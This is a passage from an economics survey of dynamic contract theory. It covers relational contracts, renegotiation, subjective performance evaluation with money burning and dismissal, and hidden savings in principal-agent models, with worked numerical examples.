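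Zhang and Zhu find that the principal typically does better to let the agent quit and hire someone new than to keep his promised payoff high enough to make him stay. She may even prefer an agent who is free to leave to one who isn't. If another type of agent becomes cheaper over time, she can design the contract so that the current agent quits at a convenient moment. Agents bear a cost whenever they move, so there are only finitely many resignations.

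### Paying an expert to train a successor

A principal's temptation to break a promise grows with the amount she owes. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) studies a case where this temptation determines the whole course of the relationship. A firm wants an expert to train a novice, but the expert earns less as the novice becomes more capable. That is his only loss from training. The firm doesn't see how much he has taught until the next period, and no court can verify it.

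If the expert taught everything at once, the firm would have no reason to pay him afterwards, and if the firm paid in advance, he would have no reason to teach. The parties can't agree on a final lesson either, because the firm wouldn't pay for it, so he wouldn't give it. Training, if it happens at all, therefore has to go on forever.

In one of Kuang and colleagues' examples, the firm earns s a period, where s is the share of the expert's knowledge that the novice has. The expert earns 0.6 − 0.5s² a period before any payments from the firm, and the discount factor is 0.8. The firm's best contract starts as follows.

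| Period | Novice's knowledge | Payment to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

The firm pays nothing up front and asks for the largest possible first lesson. After seeing the result, it pays the expert the present value of the income he will lose because of that lesson. In period 1, for example, his income falls by 0.08 a period, so the firm pays him 0.08/0.2 = 0.40. The firm is willing to pay because the next lesson will raise the novice's knowledge by 0.10, which is worth the same amount to the firm, 0.8 × 0.10/0.2 = 0.40.

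A principal who can commit often gains by postponing pay, as in the contracts under limited liability. Here the firm pays as early as it can, because spreading the 0.40 over later periods would raise what it owes then and make default more tempting.

The novice's knowledge in this example approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it. In general, Kuang and colleagues find that very impatient parties can't start training, and that moderately patient ones stop short of a complete transfer even in the long run. More patience speeds up training, but the transfer stays gradual. In the example, the first lesson covers only half of the expert's knowledge even as δ approaches one.

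An expert who retires on a known date does teach everything by then, because the novice can't hurt him afterwards. In this version, the firm would have to pay to bring a half-trained successor up to standard, so it has a further reason to keep its promises. Kuang and colleagues compare the basic model with China's former policy of requiring foreign car makers to share technology in return for market access. General Motors formed a joint venture with the Shanghai company SAIC in 1997, and SAIC launched its own brand in 2006. In 2012, General Motors was still holding back some of its most valuable technology.

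### When both sides would rather forgive

The parties can also agree to cancel a punishment, without either of them breaking a promise. They can't easily rule this out in advance. Strulovici (2011), in *Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Moral Hazard and Persistent Private Information*, quotes DeMarzo and Fishman's observation that US courts generally don't enforce clauses against renegotiation. Pearce and Stacchetti, in *Relational Contracts*, ask which threatened punishments can withstand efforts to renegotiate.

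The problem arises where the principal's profit F(W) rises with the agent's promised payoff W. A larger promise then makes both better off, so both gain if the principal forgives the agent. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's example of a manager who can pocket cash, the contract requires investors to liquidate the firm for 25 when a run of losses has reduced his stake to zero. If they raised his stake to 14.2 instead, their own claim would be worth 69.5, so both sides would rather keep the firm running.

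If the manager expects this, he no longer fears losses, and he takes the money. A renegotiation-proof contract has no point at which both parties would want to replace it, so F must not rise anywhere. DeMarzo and Sannikov achieve this by raising the lowest stake the manager can have while he runs the firm to R*, where F is flat. At R*, investors also get the same value whether the firm continues or is liquidated, so they don't mind if it closes.

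With the example's numbers, R* is about 46.5, and the investors start to pay the manager when his stake reaches about 54, compared with 26.4 before. Suppose the firm loses 1 more than expected when his stake is already at R*. The investors then hold a lottery that closes the firm with a probability of 1/46.5, or about 2 percent. If the firm survives, his stake stays at 46.5. The lottery costs him 1 on average, which is what he would gain by pocketing 1, so he still gains nothing by being dishonest. The investors get 25 whether or not the firm closes, so they gain nothing by cancelling the lottery.

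This repair reduces the credit limit from 26.4 to about 8 and the long-term debt from 60.4 to about 19. The most the investors can expect from the firm falls from 69.5 to 25, its liquidation value. A firm that needs 30 therefore can't raise the money, although it could if the investors could commit to closing the firm.

The same floor applies if the manager can leave and raise money for a new firm at once, because investors then cannot push his payoff below what he would get by leaving. The problem disappears if the investors can replace him for free. They would then lose nothing by dismissing him, so F would never rise with W and the original threat would be credible. The temptation to forgive is therefore strongest when the agent is hard to replace.

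Where the principal's profit F falls as the agent's continuation payoff W rises, the principal gains from a punishment and so has no reason to cancel it. Renegotiation is therefore less of a problem in Sannikov's career model once the agent has passed the probationary interval. For the same reason, the households in Thomas and Worrall's model would stay poor even if the contract could be renegotiated, because making them better off would cost the lender money.

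### Insurance after the work is done

A risk-averse agent and his principal can also renegotiate after he has chosen his effort but before anyone knows the result, a case Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed in a 1990 paper. By then, a risky reward can no longer affect his effort and only exposes him to risk.

In the running example with square-root utility, the principal pays 28.44 after a success and 4 after a failure, which costs her 26.00 on average. Once the agent has worked, a guaranteed payment of 25 is just as good for him. If she then offers him 25.50 instead of the risky contract, both gain. But an agent who expects this offer won't work.

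In Fudenberg and Tirole's solution, the agent works only some of the time, so the principal can't be sure whether he worked. She is like an insurer who can't tell careful customers from careless ones. If she offers full insurance, an agent who shirked takes it too, and she overpays him. The original contract can therefore survive renegotiation, with a safe payment of 16 for agents who admit they shirked and the risky payment for those who worked.

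Suppose the agent works with probability x. If the principal slightly narrows the utility gap between success and failure, she saves 0.6 per unit of narrowing on an agent who worked, but she has to pay an agent who shirked 2.4 more per unit to keep him from claiming that he worked. She leaves the contract alone only if 0.6x ≤ 2.4(1 − x), so x can be at most 0.8, and the agent must shirk at least a fifth of the time. If she raised the agent's expected utility from pay when he works from 5 to 6, the limit would rise to 0.83, because insuring a better-paid shirker costs her more. This is why the principal in Fudenberg and Tirole's model may choose to leave the agent a rent.

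### Which alternatives count?

Whether a contract survives renegotiation depends on which alternatives the parties are allowed to consider, and economists disagree about which those should be. Strulovici (2022), in *Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Persistent States*, which replaces his 2011 paper, notes that no definition has universal support. A weak test, internal consistency, requires only that the parties never both prefer another part of the same agreement to the part they have reached. Two parties who never cooperate pass this test. A strong test compares the agreement with every other internally consistent one, and sometimes no agreement passes it.

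Strulovici's own test lies between them. He applies it to an agent who privately observes a persistent income. In this case, a principal with full commitment would have to keep track of more than W. Under the utility functions Strulovici assumes, the parties can adapt terms that suit an agent with one income and promised utility to an agent with another, so they can replace worse terms with better ones. Every truthful contract that survives the test is therefore described by a single constant, which measures how strongly the agent's promised utility responds to his reports.

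Renegotiation simplifies the contract but does not necessarily protect the agent. In the 2011 version, his promised utility still falls without bound. In the 2022 version, his utility from current consumption always tends to decline, but whether he ends in misery depends on how persistent and how volatile his income is.

### Bargaining after a broken promise

Levin assumed that the relationship breaks down if the principal withholds a bonus. Watson calls such models "passive contracting", because the parties never negotiate. In *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Miller, Olsen and Watson, 2020), the parties bargain at the start of every period, whatever has happened before. They always agree on the best way to continue and split the gain according to their bargaining power. A party who has broken a promise can lose only by entering the negotiation in a weaker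 position.

In their example, a worker's effort costs him 0.25 a period and earns his manager 1, and the discount factor is 0.75. A monitoring system detects shirking with probability m and costs m/2 a period. The worker makes an effort if

0.25 ≤ 3 × m × D,

where 3 is δ/(1 − δ) and D is the difference, per period, between the best and the worst terms he can get in future talks. If a broken promise ended the relationship, D could be as large as the whole surplus before monitoring costs, 0.75, and m = 0.11 would be enough.

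With bargaining, D is much smaller. Suppose both sides have equal bargaining power. On the best terms for the worker, he does nothing until they agree, so he gets half of the surplus, 0.375. On the worst terms, he works even without an agreement but still keeps a rent of 0.25/m − 0.25 because monitoring is imperfect. D is 0.375 minus this rent, and m must be at least 0.53. If the worker had no bargaining power, D would never be positive and he would never work, because a manager who withheld his bonus could negotiate the same profit again.

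The parties can do better with a contract that calls for mild monitoring now and perfect monitoring from next period on. Perfect monitoring later eliminates the worker's rent on the worst terms and raises D to 0.375, so m = 0.22 is enough today. When the next period comes, they renegotiate and again choose m = 0.22 for the current period and perfect monitoring afterwards.

| Arrangement | Monitoring in use | Joint payoff per period |
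|---|---|---|
| A broken promise ends the relationship | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Bargaining, same monitoring every period | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Bargaining, strict terms from next period | 0.22 | 0.64 |

The strict terms would take effect only if the talks failed, which never happens in equilibrium. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is why many organizations have strict formal rules on matters such as attendance but allow a good deal of flexibility in practice.

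## What if only the principal can judge the work?

The relational contracts in the previous section assume that both sides see how the work turned out, even if a court can't. Often only the principal knows. For example, only an analyst's boss knows how useful she found his report. Economists call this kind of private judgement a subjective evaluation.

The agent must be worse off after a bad result, or he won't work. But if the principal gains by reporting a bad result, she will report one every time, and an agent who expects this won't work either. Her payoff must therefore be the same whatever she reports, so what the agent loses after a bad report must go to neither of them.

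### Why value has to be destroyed

MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, solves the single-period case. In the running example, the agent works only if he gets 3.33 more after a success than after a failure. Suppose the principal pays 1.33 whatever she reports. If she reports a success, the agent keeps it. If she reports a failure, the 1.33 goes to a charity that neither of them cares about, along with a 2.00 fine from the agent, so he is 3.33 worse off than after a success. The principal has no reason to lie because she pays 1.33 either way. The agent's expected pay is 1.00, which covers his effort.

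Economists call this money burning. Baseball teams do something similar when they fine a player and give the money to charity. Money burning costs the parties 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.33 on average, the same loss as in the partnerships discussed earlier, where punishments benefited nobody. The principal keeps 1.67 of the surplus of 2. If the agent can't pay fines, the principal has to put up the full 3.33 every time, which is more than the 3 his work earns her on average, so she doesn't ask for effort.

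MacLeod also found that pay varies less with performance than it would if a court could verify the results. Suppose there are three grades, and an agent who works gets a "poor" 2 percent of the time and a "mediocre" 8 percent of the time, while one who shirks gets them 12 and 28 percent of the time. If the principal burns money only after a "poor", she has to burn 10 to deter shirking, and the expected loss is 0.20. If she burned the same amount after either grade, it would be 0.33. A "mediocre" is weaker evidence of shirking, so punishing it would only add to the waste, and everyone except the worst performers gets the same pay.

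Money burning can also represent conflict at work. An employee who thinks he did well but gets no bonus may quit or do damage, and a principal who expects this will be less willing to withhold a bonus he has earned. Suppose the agent recognizes a success nine times in ten and mistakes a failure for a success twice in ten. If he does damage of 3.70 whenever he feels cheated, a principal who withholds an earned bonus saves 3.33 but expects to lose 0.9 × 3.70 = 3.33, so she gains nothing. When she pays every earned bonus, damage occurs only if the agent fails, which happens one time in ten, and believes he succeeded. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 3.70 = 0.07. It would be zero if the two sides always agreed, so the cost of subjective evaluation comes from disagreement.

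Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, return to MacLeod's problem and assume the two sides' opinions of the work are correlated. They show that a risk-averse agent's pay should depend only on the principal's opinion if her information is more precise than the agent's. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, study which side reveals its opinion first, and conclude that contracts for expert agents such as physicians and financial advisers are especially hard to design.

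Adding a third person can make the waste unnecessary. In the 2005 version of his paper on private evaluations, William Fuchs suggests a contest between two agents for a fixed prize. The principal must pay the prize to one of them, so she gains nothing by lying. In the running example, an agent who shirks lowers his chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.35, so the prize must be at least 1/0.15 = 6.67. The principal could also hire a supervisor on a fixed salary to judge the work. But agents can collude or sabotage each other in a contest, and either side can bribe a supervisor.

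### Dismissal as the price of a bad report

The parties can destroy value by ending their relationship. Levin's 2003 paper uses this possibility when only the principal sees the results of the work. The principal pays a bonus of 3.33 after a success. If she withholds it, a public lottery decides whether the relationship ends.

Suppose the principal keeps the whole surplus. The relationship is then worth 1.67/0.1 = 16.67 to her, or 15 if it starts next period. A 22 percent chance of losing 15 costs her an expected 3.33, exactly what she saves by not paying, so she is willing to tell the truth. The parties need a discount factor of at least 0.67, compared with 0.625 when both see the result.

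Levin assumed that the principal reveals her evaluation every period. Under that assumption the loss stays at 0.33 a period, a sixth of the surplus, however patient the parties are.

### One fire at the end

Fuchs (2007), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, studies the case where only the principal can judge the agent's work. If the relationship has a fixed end date, the principal does best to tell the agent nothing until the last period and to burn money only if every result was a failure.

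With ten periods in the running example, an honest agent fails every time with probability one in ten billion. If that happens, the principal has to burn 1/(0.3 × 0.1⁹), or about 3.33 billion, in first-period money. The expected loss is 0.33, the same as for one period.

To check that the agent works, suppose he shirks once. This makes ten failures four times as likely and raises his expected loss by 1, from 0.33 to 1.33. Shirking in the first period saves him 1, so he is just willing to work. Discounting reduces the saving to 0.90 if he shirks in the second period and 0.39 if he shirks in the tenth, but his expected loss still rises by 1. Only the first period's incentive constraint binds, so neither the discount factor nor the length of the contract affects the expected loss.

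If the principal instead burned 3.33 after each failure, she would lose 2.17 over the ten periods, out of a total surplus of 13.03. With a single evaluation at the end, she loses 0.33, because one threat motivates the agent in all ten periods, as with the delayed reports in the earlier partnerships. She also can't burn money if the agent succeeded in any period. For example, if she burned money after a success in the fourth period and failures in the other nine, the agent would have less reason to succeed in the fourth.

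A fine of billions for work that costs 1 a period can't be taken literally. As the end date moves further away, the amount to be burned grows without limit and the burning is put off indefinitely. If no money can be burned, a relationship with a known end can't motivate the agent at all. He shirks in the last period because there is nothing left to destroy. This means that nothing in the second-to-last period can affect the future, so he shirks then too, and so on back to the start.

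### Constant pay and no feedback

If the relationship has no end date, the parties can burn value through dismissal, but no more than the relationship's surplus. In Fuchs's model of reviews at fixed intervals, the principal pays a constant wage equal to the average output, which is 3 in the running example. She earns nothing whether the agent stays or goes, so she has no reason to lie about his results, and he has the whole surplus to lose. At the end of each review period, she dismisses him with some probability if every result was a failure. Otherwise he starts the next period with a clean record.

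| Discount factor | Longest possible review | Chance of dismissal after failing every time | Share of the surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 period | 22% | 16.7% |
| 0.99 | 2 periods | 19% | 8.4% |
| 0.999 | 3 periods | 18% | 5.6% |

Fuchs proves that the loss goes to zero as the discount factor approaches one.

Reviews waste information, because the principal discards the agent's record after each one. Fuchs could not fully solve for the best contract, but he showed that it can always take a form in which the agent gets a constant wage, works every period until the principal dismisses him, and hears nothing about his performance in the meantime. Bonuses add nothing, because the principal would have to be indifferent about paying them.

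Although the principal treats the agent uniformly, she keeps track of everything. A success never makes dismissal more likely. If a record carries any risk of dismissal, replacing one of its successes with a failure makes dismissal certain. If she is going to dismiss the agent next period whatever he does, she should do it now, even though he doesn't know where he stands and would have worked for one more period.

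The contract is simplest in the case Shapiro and Stiglitz studied, where an honest worker never fails and the principal can review him every period at no loss. They assumed this contract, and Fuchs later proved it optimal.

### Why promised utility no longer works

In earlier sections, one number, the agent's promised utility W, could replace his whole record because both sides knew it. Here only the principal knows the agent's results, so only she knows his continuation payoff.

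In the two-period review at a discount factor of 0.99, failing twice costs the agent 33.3 in expected terms. If he failed in the first period, he faces an expected loss of 3.33 even if he works in the second. If he succeeded, he faces none. The principal knows whether he failed, but an agent who worked knows only the average expected loss, 0.33.

An agent who shirked in the first period thinks failure is more likely and expects to lose 1.33 if he works in the second. So two agents with the same contract and the same treatment so far can value their future differently because of what they did in private. The principal doesn't know when an agent has shirked, so she gets a shirker's expectations wrong.

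Shirking also changes the agent's later incentives. Working in the second period reduces his expected losses by 1.00 if he worked in the first period and by 4.00 if he shirked. In this contract, shirking once makes him keener to work afterwards, so it is enough to check that he wouldn't gain by shirking only in the first period. In other contracts, it could make him keener to shirk again. Checking one shirk at a time then can't rule out plans to shirk repeatedly, and the recursive method depends on that shortcut. Fuchs therefore had to take a contract, change it slightly and show that the change did no harm.

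### When the agent has his own opinion

Fuchs assumed that the agent learns nothing about his results until the principal dismisses him. But most people have some idea of how they are doing, so they can work less after a good start.

In *Optimal Efficiency-Wage Contracts with Subjective Evaluation*, Chan and Zheng (2008) define ρ as the proportion by which the agent's good impression of his own work lowers the chance that the principal saw a failure. For example, if that chance is 0.1 on average when he works and 0.05 when he also thinks he did well, ρ is 0.5. Burning money only after a complete run of failures remains the best contract as long as ρ is at most 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.9, this holds only if the agent's good impression lowers the chance of a failure from 0.10 to no less than 0.09.

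When ρ is larger, the principal still waits until the end, but the punishment depends on when the agent last succeeded. With two periods and ρ = 0.5, she burns 34.67 after two failures, 1.33 after a success followed by a failure, and nothing after a failure followed by a success. The agent therefore has a reason to keep working after an early success, and he can always make up for an early failure. If two agents each succeed once, the one who succeeds later is paid more.

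The loss over T periods is

0.33 × [δᵀ⁻¹ + ρ × (1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻²)],

where 0.33 is the loss for a single period. Over ten periods at δ = 0.9, it rises from 0.33 when ρ is 0.1 to 1.15 when ρ is 0.5. If the agent knows exactly what the principal saw, it reaches 2.17, as much as burning money after each failure.

This seems to contradict the example of the agent who does damage when he feels cheated, where agreement between the two sides made incentives cheaper. The results differ because the agent in that example can act on his opinion and so keep the principal honest, while in Chan and Zheng's contract he can only use it to decide when to shirk.

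### Will the principal wait?

Fuchs's contract also requires the principal, in the two-period review, to ignore a failure in the second period if the first was a success. Zhu (2018), in *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts*, argues that nothing makes her do this, because no one can see how she turns private impressions into a report. An equilibrium that relies on her following a complicated rule therefore assumes a kind of commitment she doesn't have.

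In the second period, the principal's later payoff is the same whatever she reports, so she cares about her reporting rule only for the effort it produces now. Under Fuchs's rule, shirking in the second period raises the chance of a bad report by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If she judged the second period alone, shirking would raise that chance by 0.30. She therefore wants to ignore the first period, and an agent who foresees this has no reason to work in it.

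Zhu excludes equilibria that need such commitment, and the best remaining contract looks much like the one in Shapiro and Stiglitz. The agent gets a constant wage above his outside option. The principal reports only "pass" or "fail", based on the agent's performance since the last report, and the agent may lose his job after a "fail".

Under this contract, better information can increase the expected loss, a strange consequence that Zhu develops in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?* (2018). A principal who wants the strongest incentive today gives the agent a bad report for any evidence of shirking, however weak. Suppose that, besides the result, she starts to get a vague impression of the agent's attitude, which is bad 45 percent of the time if he works and 85 percent if he shirks. The impression is independent of the result, and she now gives him a bad report if either is bad.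 An agent who works gets a bad report with probability 0.505 and one who shirks with probability 0.91, so the expected loss rises from 0.33 to 0.505/(0.91 − 0.505) = 1.25 a period.

If she could commit to failing him only when both were bad, the loss would be 0.15, so the new information would help. Since she can't, the parties protect themselves in advance by making a "fail" less painful, and effort drops. In Zhu's own example, the principal at first learns only about rare accidents, which are strong evidence. When she also sees a continuous noisy signal, the contract collapses and the agent stops working. But Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that more evidence generally improves the contract when both sides see it.

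### A coin balanced on its edge

All of these contracts, including Zhu's, make the principal exactly indifferent between giving a good and a bad report and rely on her to tell the truth. In *Robust Relational Contracts with Subjective Performance Evaluation*, Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2024) ask what happens if she has some other reason to prefer one report.

In Levin's contract, withholding the bonus saves the principal 3.33 but creates a 22 percent chance that she loses a relationship worth 15. If she privately learns that business will be one percent better than expected, the relationship is worth 15.15 and withholding the bonus costs her an expected 3.37, so she pays it even after a failure. If she learns that business will be one percent worse, withholding it costs her only 3.30, so she keeps the money even after a success. The bonus then depends on her business outlook rather than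 the agent's work, so he shirks.

Bhaskar and colleagues assume that such shocks persist slightly from one period to the next and can be arbitrarily small. They prove that if the agent doesn't randomize his effort, then in the only equilibrium that survives, he always shirks and the principal never pays a bonus. Reviews over several periods fail as well. Giving the money to charity doesn't help, since the principal may care a little more or less about the charity than the agent thinks.

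The principal can restore effort by letting the agent occasionally shirk at random and having both of them report at the same time. He reports whether he worked, and she reports whether the result was good. Because he sometimes shirks, a bad result makes it more likely that he will admit to shirking, so her observation helps her predict his report. Small fines can then make honesty strictly better for both. If the agent in the running example shirks 5 percent of the time, the following fines work.

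| | Principal reports a success | Principal reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says he worked | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| Agent says he shirked | 0.095 | 0 |

The principal keeps the fine, but the pair of reports also creates a small extra chance that the relationship ends, which lowers her expected payoff by twice the fine. On balance, she loses as much as the agent does. After a failure, she expects to lose 0.051 if she admits it and 0.063 if she claims a success. After a success, she expects to lose 0.058 if she reports it truthfully and 0.059 if she lies. These differences are small, so fines of this size protect the contract only against very small shocks. Larger fines would protect it better but would end more good relationships.

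The parties can make the added cost as small as they like, so they come close to what Levin's contract achieves. They again need long reviews and a great deal of patience to come close to full efficiency. In one version, the agent can shirk in at most one period of each review. In another, he either works throughout or shirks throughout, and earns a bonus if he has enough successes.

Bhaskar and colleagues consider the second version more realistic than Fuchs's contract. Under Fuchs's rule, an agent who shirked in all ten periods would still avoid punishment 99.99 percent of the time, so the stakes have to be enormous. In the second version, a consistent worker almost always reaches the target, a consistent shirker almost never does, and the bonus is close to the total cost of the agent's effort. They point out that many firms ask employees to evaluate themselves in performance reviews. Having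 a manager write the evaluation while the owner pays the bonus would also help keep either side from hearing the other's report first.

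## What if the agent saves in secret or effort has lasting effects?

A principal who judges the work in private knows something about the agent's prospects that the agent doesn't. The agent can also have private information, because his past choices may have effects the principal can't see. He may have saved money, or neglected a machine that will break down next year. Promised utility W is then an incomplete summary of the past, because it measures what the contract is worth only to an agent who has done as he was told.

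### Why saving and shirking go together

Under the inverse Euler equation, the agent's marginal utility of consumption is lower today than it will be on average next period, so he wants to save. Sannikov's model and most of the others so far assume that he can't, but most employers have no control over their employees' savings.

Suppose the agent receives a flat payment today and works only next period, when his pay depends on the result. His utility is the square root of his consumption, nobody discounts, and savings earn no interest. If he works, he succeeds with probability 0.9. The cheapest contract that makes him work and gives him a total utility of 9 pays 25 today, then 28.44 after a success or 4 after a failure. It satisfies the inverse Euler equation, because the marginal cost of utility is 10 today and averages 0.9 × 10.67 + 0.1 × 4 = 10 next period.

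If the agent can save in secret, the contract no longer makes him work. His marginal utility is 0.100 today. Next period it averages 0.109 if he works and 0.156 if he shirks, because shirking makes him four times as likely to fail and be short of money. He would therefore save 1.58 if he works, which raises his total utility from 9.000 to 9.007, and 5.95 if he shirks, which raises it to 9.145. Without savings, the contract made him exactly indifferent between working and shirking, so the larger gain leads him to shirk.

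Shirking and secret saving each make the other more attractive. Mitchell and Zhang (2010) explain in *Unemployment Insurance with Hidden Savings* that an agent who shirks saves because he expects bad results, and his savings make those results easier to bear. To prevent this, the principal has to pay less today and more next period, which removes the reason to save, and also widen the gap between the rewards for success and failure.

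| What the contract prevents | Pay today | Pay after a success | Pay after a failure | Expected cost | Utility from shirking and saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking alone | 25.00 | 28.44 | 4.00 | 51.00 | 9.15 |
| Shirking alone and saving alone | 23.06 | 30.59 | 4.83 | 51.08 | 9.08 |
| Both, and the two combined | 22.45 | 31.69 | 3.82 | 51.35 | 9.00 |

If the principal could see the agent's effort, she would pay 25 in each period, or 50 in total. Secret saving therefore raises the cost of hidden effort from 1.00 to 1.35. Most of the increase comes from the combined deviation, which the principal would miss if she checked each temptation separately.

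### A second promise

W is no longer enough because it measures how much utility the agent will get but not how much he will want to save. A guaranteed payment of 25 next period and a payment of either 28.44 or 4 both give a working agent an average utility from pay of 5. But his marginal utility is 0.100 with the first and averages 0.109 with the second. If he is paid 25 today, only the second gives him a reason to save.

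Werning, in *Repeated Moral-Hazard with Unmonitored Wealth*, solves this by tracking a second number, the agent's marginal utility in the previous period. His average marginal utility this period can't exceed that number, because otherwise he would have gained by saving more. If he can also borrow in secret, his average marginal utility this period must equal last period's. The principal's cost becomes a function of both numbers. Each period she chooses effort, pay and a new pair of numbers for each result. The same self-generation argument as before gives the set of pairs she can promise.

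The contract can leave the agent with no savings, since the principal can do any saving for him. This assumes that his account earns no more than hers. If his earned more, the two could gain without limit by moving money into it.

Werning's method uses the first-order approach, so it rules out only small changes in effort and saving, and the agent may still gain from a larger change. The method still gives an upper limit on the principal's profit, because a contract that prevents every deviation also prevents the small ones. Werning reports that the limit appears to be exact in many of the cases he computed. Matthias Doepke and Robert Townsend instead used linear programming to check every combination of deviations, but many constraints remained even after they had greatly reduced the number.

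In continuous time, Nakajima (2021), in *Principal-Agent Problems with Hidden Savings in Continuous Time*, arrives at the same two variables in a different way. The agent's payoff depends on his secret wealth, so a full description would list his payoff at every level of wealth. But if the contract leads him to save nothing, the principal needs to know only his payoff at zero wealth, which is W, and how much one more unit of wealth would add to it, which is his marginal utility. Nakajima concludes, without assuming a particular utility function, that the principal's problem has the same form as it would if the first-order approach were valid. The result applies to contracts with a fixed end date under which the agent chooses to save nothing, so anyone who solves the two equations must still check that the solution is such a contract.

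### All-or-nothing effort

The second contract in the table shows how the first-order approach can fail. Under it, the agent gains nothing by saving if he works or by shirking if he doesn't save, but he gains by shirking and saving together.

The difficulty is easiest to see if the agent can work with any probability between zero and one. Under the first contract in the table, he gets 9.000 at every probability if he can't save. If he can, he gets 9.007 by always working, 9.062 by working half the time and 9.145 by never working. Working half the time gives him less than the average of the other two, 9.076, so the graph of his payoff bends upwards and the payoff is highest at one end. A probability between zero and one can therefore satisfy the first-order condition and still be a poor choice.

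Kocherlakota (2004), in *Figuring out the Impact of Hidden Savings on Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, proved that the approach can fail in this way when the disutility of effort is linear. An effort of one half then causes half as much disutility as full effort and achieves half as much, so it is equivalent to working half the time. In his model, a government insures an unemployed person whose job search and savings are both hidden. The best contract keeps the person's consumption constant during unemployment and raises it to a higher constant level when he finds a job, however long that took.

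Mitchell and Zhang disagree with part of this. Kocherlakota assumes that the government wants an intermediate level of search, which is possible only if the person would like to borrow and can't. He must be so short of money today that he wouldn't save even if he searched less. But with linear costs, the government is indifferent between that level of search and full effort if his consumption stays the same. It could therefore ask for full effort and then gain by moving some of his consumption to an earlier date, which he values. So in Mitchell and Zhang's model, which uses exponential utility, the government asks either for full effort throughout or for none.

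Letting the person rest for even one period before he starts searching is a mistake, because he can use that period to save. With a discount factor of 0.9, the government does better to hold a lottery at the start. The lottery gives him a 90 percent chance of having to search from the first day and a 10 percent chance of being allowed to rest forever.

The hardest person for this contract to deter from shirking is one who has never searched and has saved all along, because he has the most money and is best placed to shirk again. The first-order approach misses his temptation because it checks only the choices of someone who has always searched. Mitchell and Zhang find that consumption falls faster during unemployment than it would if the government could see savings. People who start with larger insurance claims lose them fastest and eventually have less than those who started with smaller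 ones. The government can achieve this with a benefit that rises during unemployment and a constant tax on those who find work.

The first-order approach is more likely to be valid when each extra unit of effort is harder or less productive than the last. Abraham, Koehne and Pavoni (2011) give conditions that make it valid in a two-period problem with hidden savings. The agent must not become more risk-averse as he gets richer, better results must be stronger evidence of effort, and each extra unit of effort must cut the chance of a poor result by a smaller percentage than the last. The running example violates the last condition because the first half of the agent's effort cuts his chance of failure by 38 percent, from 0.40 to 0.25, and the second half cuts it by 60 percent, from 0.25 to 0.10.

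### How much insurance survives?

Hidden savings can do more damage when the agent hides his income, as in Thomas and Worrall's model. Suppose the market interest rate is 11 percent, and a lender gives a household 1 after a bad report and asks for 1 back next period. After a good period, the household could claim a bad one, invest the money, repay the loan and keep 0.11. Franklin Allen showed in 1985 that if households can secretly borrow and save at the lender's own interest rate, they always report whatever history brings them the payments with the highest present value. The lender must then give the payments for every history the same present value, so it can offer only what households could arrange for themselves by borrowing and saving.

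Cole and Kocherlakota (2001), in *Efficient Allocations with Hidden Income and Hidden Storage*, reach the same conclusion for households that can save in secret but not borrow. This is more surprising, because the planner can offer these households early payments, which they can't get by borrowing. A household that is short of money will accept payments with a lower present value if they come early, while one with a good income won't. The planner could use this difference to tell them apart, but only by giving less to the household that needs more, which is the opposite of good insurance. The best the planner can do is to give everyone the same present value and let them spread it over time. A market in which households trade risk-free bonds achieves this.

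The result requires that households don't become more risk-averse as they get richer. In a closed economy, it also requires households to be willing enough to save. A return on savings of at least 1/δ guarantees this, as does a worst possible income of zero, but a return slightly below 1/δ or a very low worst income can also be enough. If the market interest rate is above the return on storage, the planner can improve on the market by, in effect, charging high-income households for the right to save and giving the proceeds to the others.

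Households can lose insurance and still keep most of the benefit of credit. In Myerson's example, they valued ordinary borrowing and saving almost as much as a contract with a banker who controlled their savings. *Unemployment insurance and the role of self-insurance* (2002) finds something similar for public policy. In its simulations, making benefits depend on a worker's unemployment history raises welfare a lot if savings are visible, and much less if they are hidden.

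Savings can also help insurance. In *Efficient Risk Sharing with Limited Commitment and Storage*, Ábrahám and Laczó (2017) study people who don't hide their income or effort but may walk away from an insurance arrangement. A common store of goods gives them more reason to stay, so it can improve insurance even if they can also save in private.

### When a bank account does no harm

Drew Fudenberg, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1990 that the agent's access to a bank can even make long contracts unnecessary. A series of short contracts does as well as a long one if four conditions hold:

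- The parties can base pay on all the information they share.
- The agent can borrow and save on the same terms as the principal.
- Whenever they sign a new contract, each side knows the other's preferences over future contracts and what the agent's effort can achieve.
- The principal's best profit always falls as the agent's promised utility rises.

A long-term contract is useful only if it commits the parties to something they would not choose later. The last condition rules out punishments that both parties would rather cancel, which limited liability often creates. The second condition removes the need for the principal to spread rewards over time, because the agent can do it himself.

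Secret savings usually violate the third condition, since the principal doesn't know how rich the agent is and wealth affects his willingness to work. Exponential utility with a monetary cost of effort avoids the problem. Suppose the agent's utility is −exp(−c), where c is his consumption minus the money cost of effort, and he discounts at 0.9. If he has an extra 10 in the bank, he can consume 1 more in every period, which multiplies his payoffs from working and from shirking by the same number. So the same bonus motivates him whether he is rich or poor. In the running example, he needs a bonus of 3.10 for a success. (This is less than 3.33 because working also makes his income less risky.) He puts the bonus in the bank and consumes 0.31 more in every period from then on, much as he would under a long contract with small permanent raises.

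Williams (2015), in *A Solvable Continuous Time Dynamic Principal-Agent Model*, uses the same utility function but makes the principal risk-averse too and lets her assets carry over from one date to the next. Each change matters on its own, because the 1990 result about short contracts requires a risk-neutral principal, and the finding that the best contract ignores history requires a technology that also ignores history. The best contract in Williams's model therefore depends on past results, but he can still solve for it exactly.

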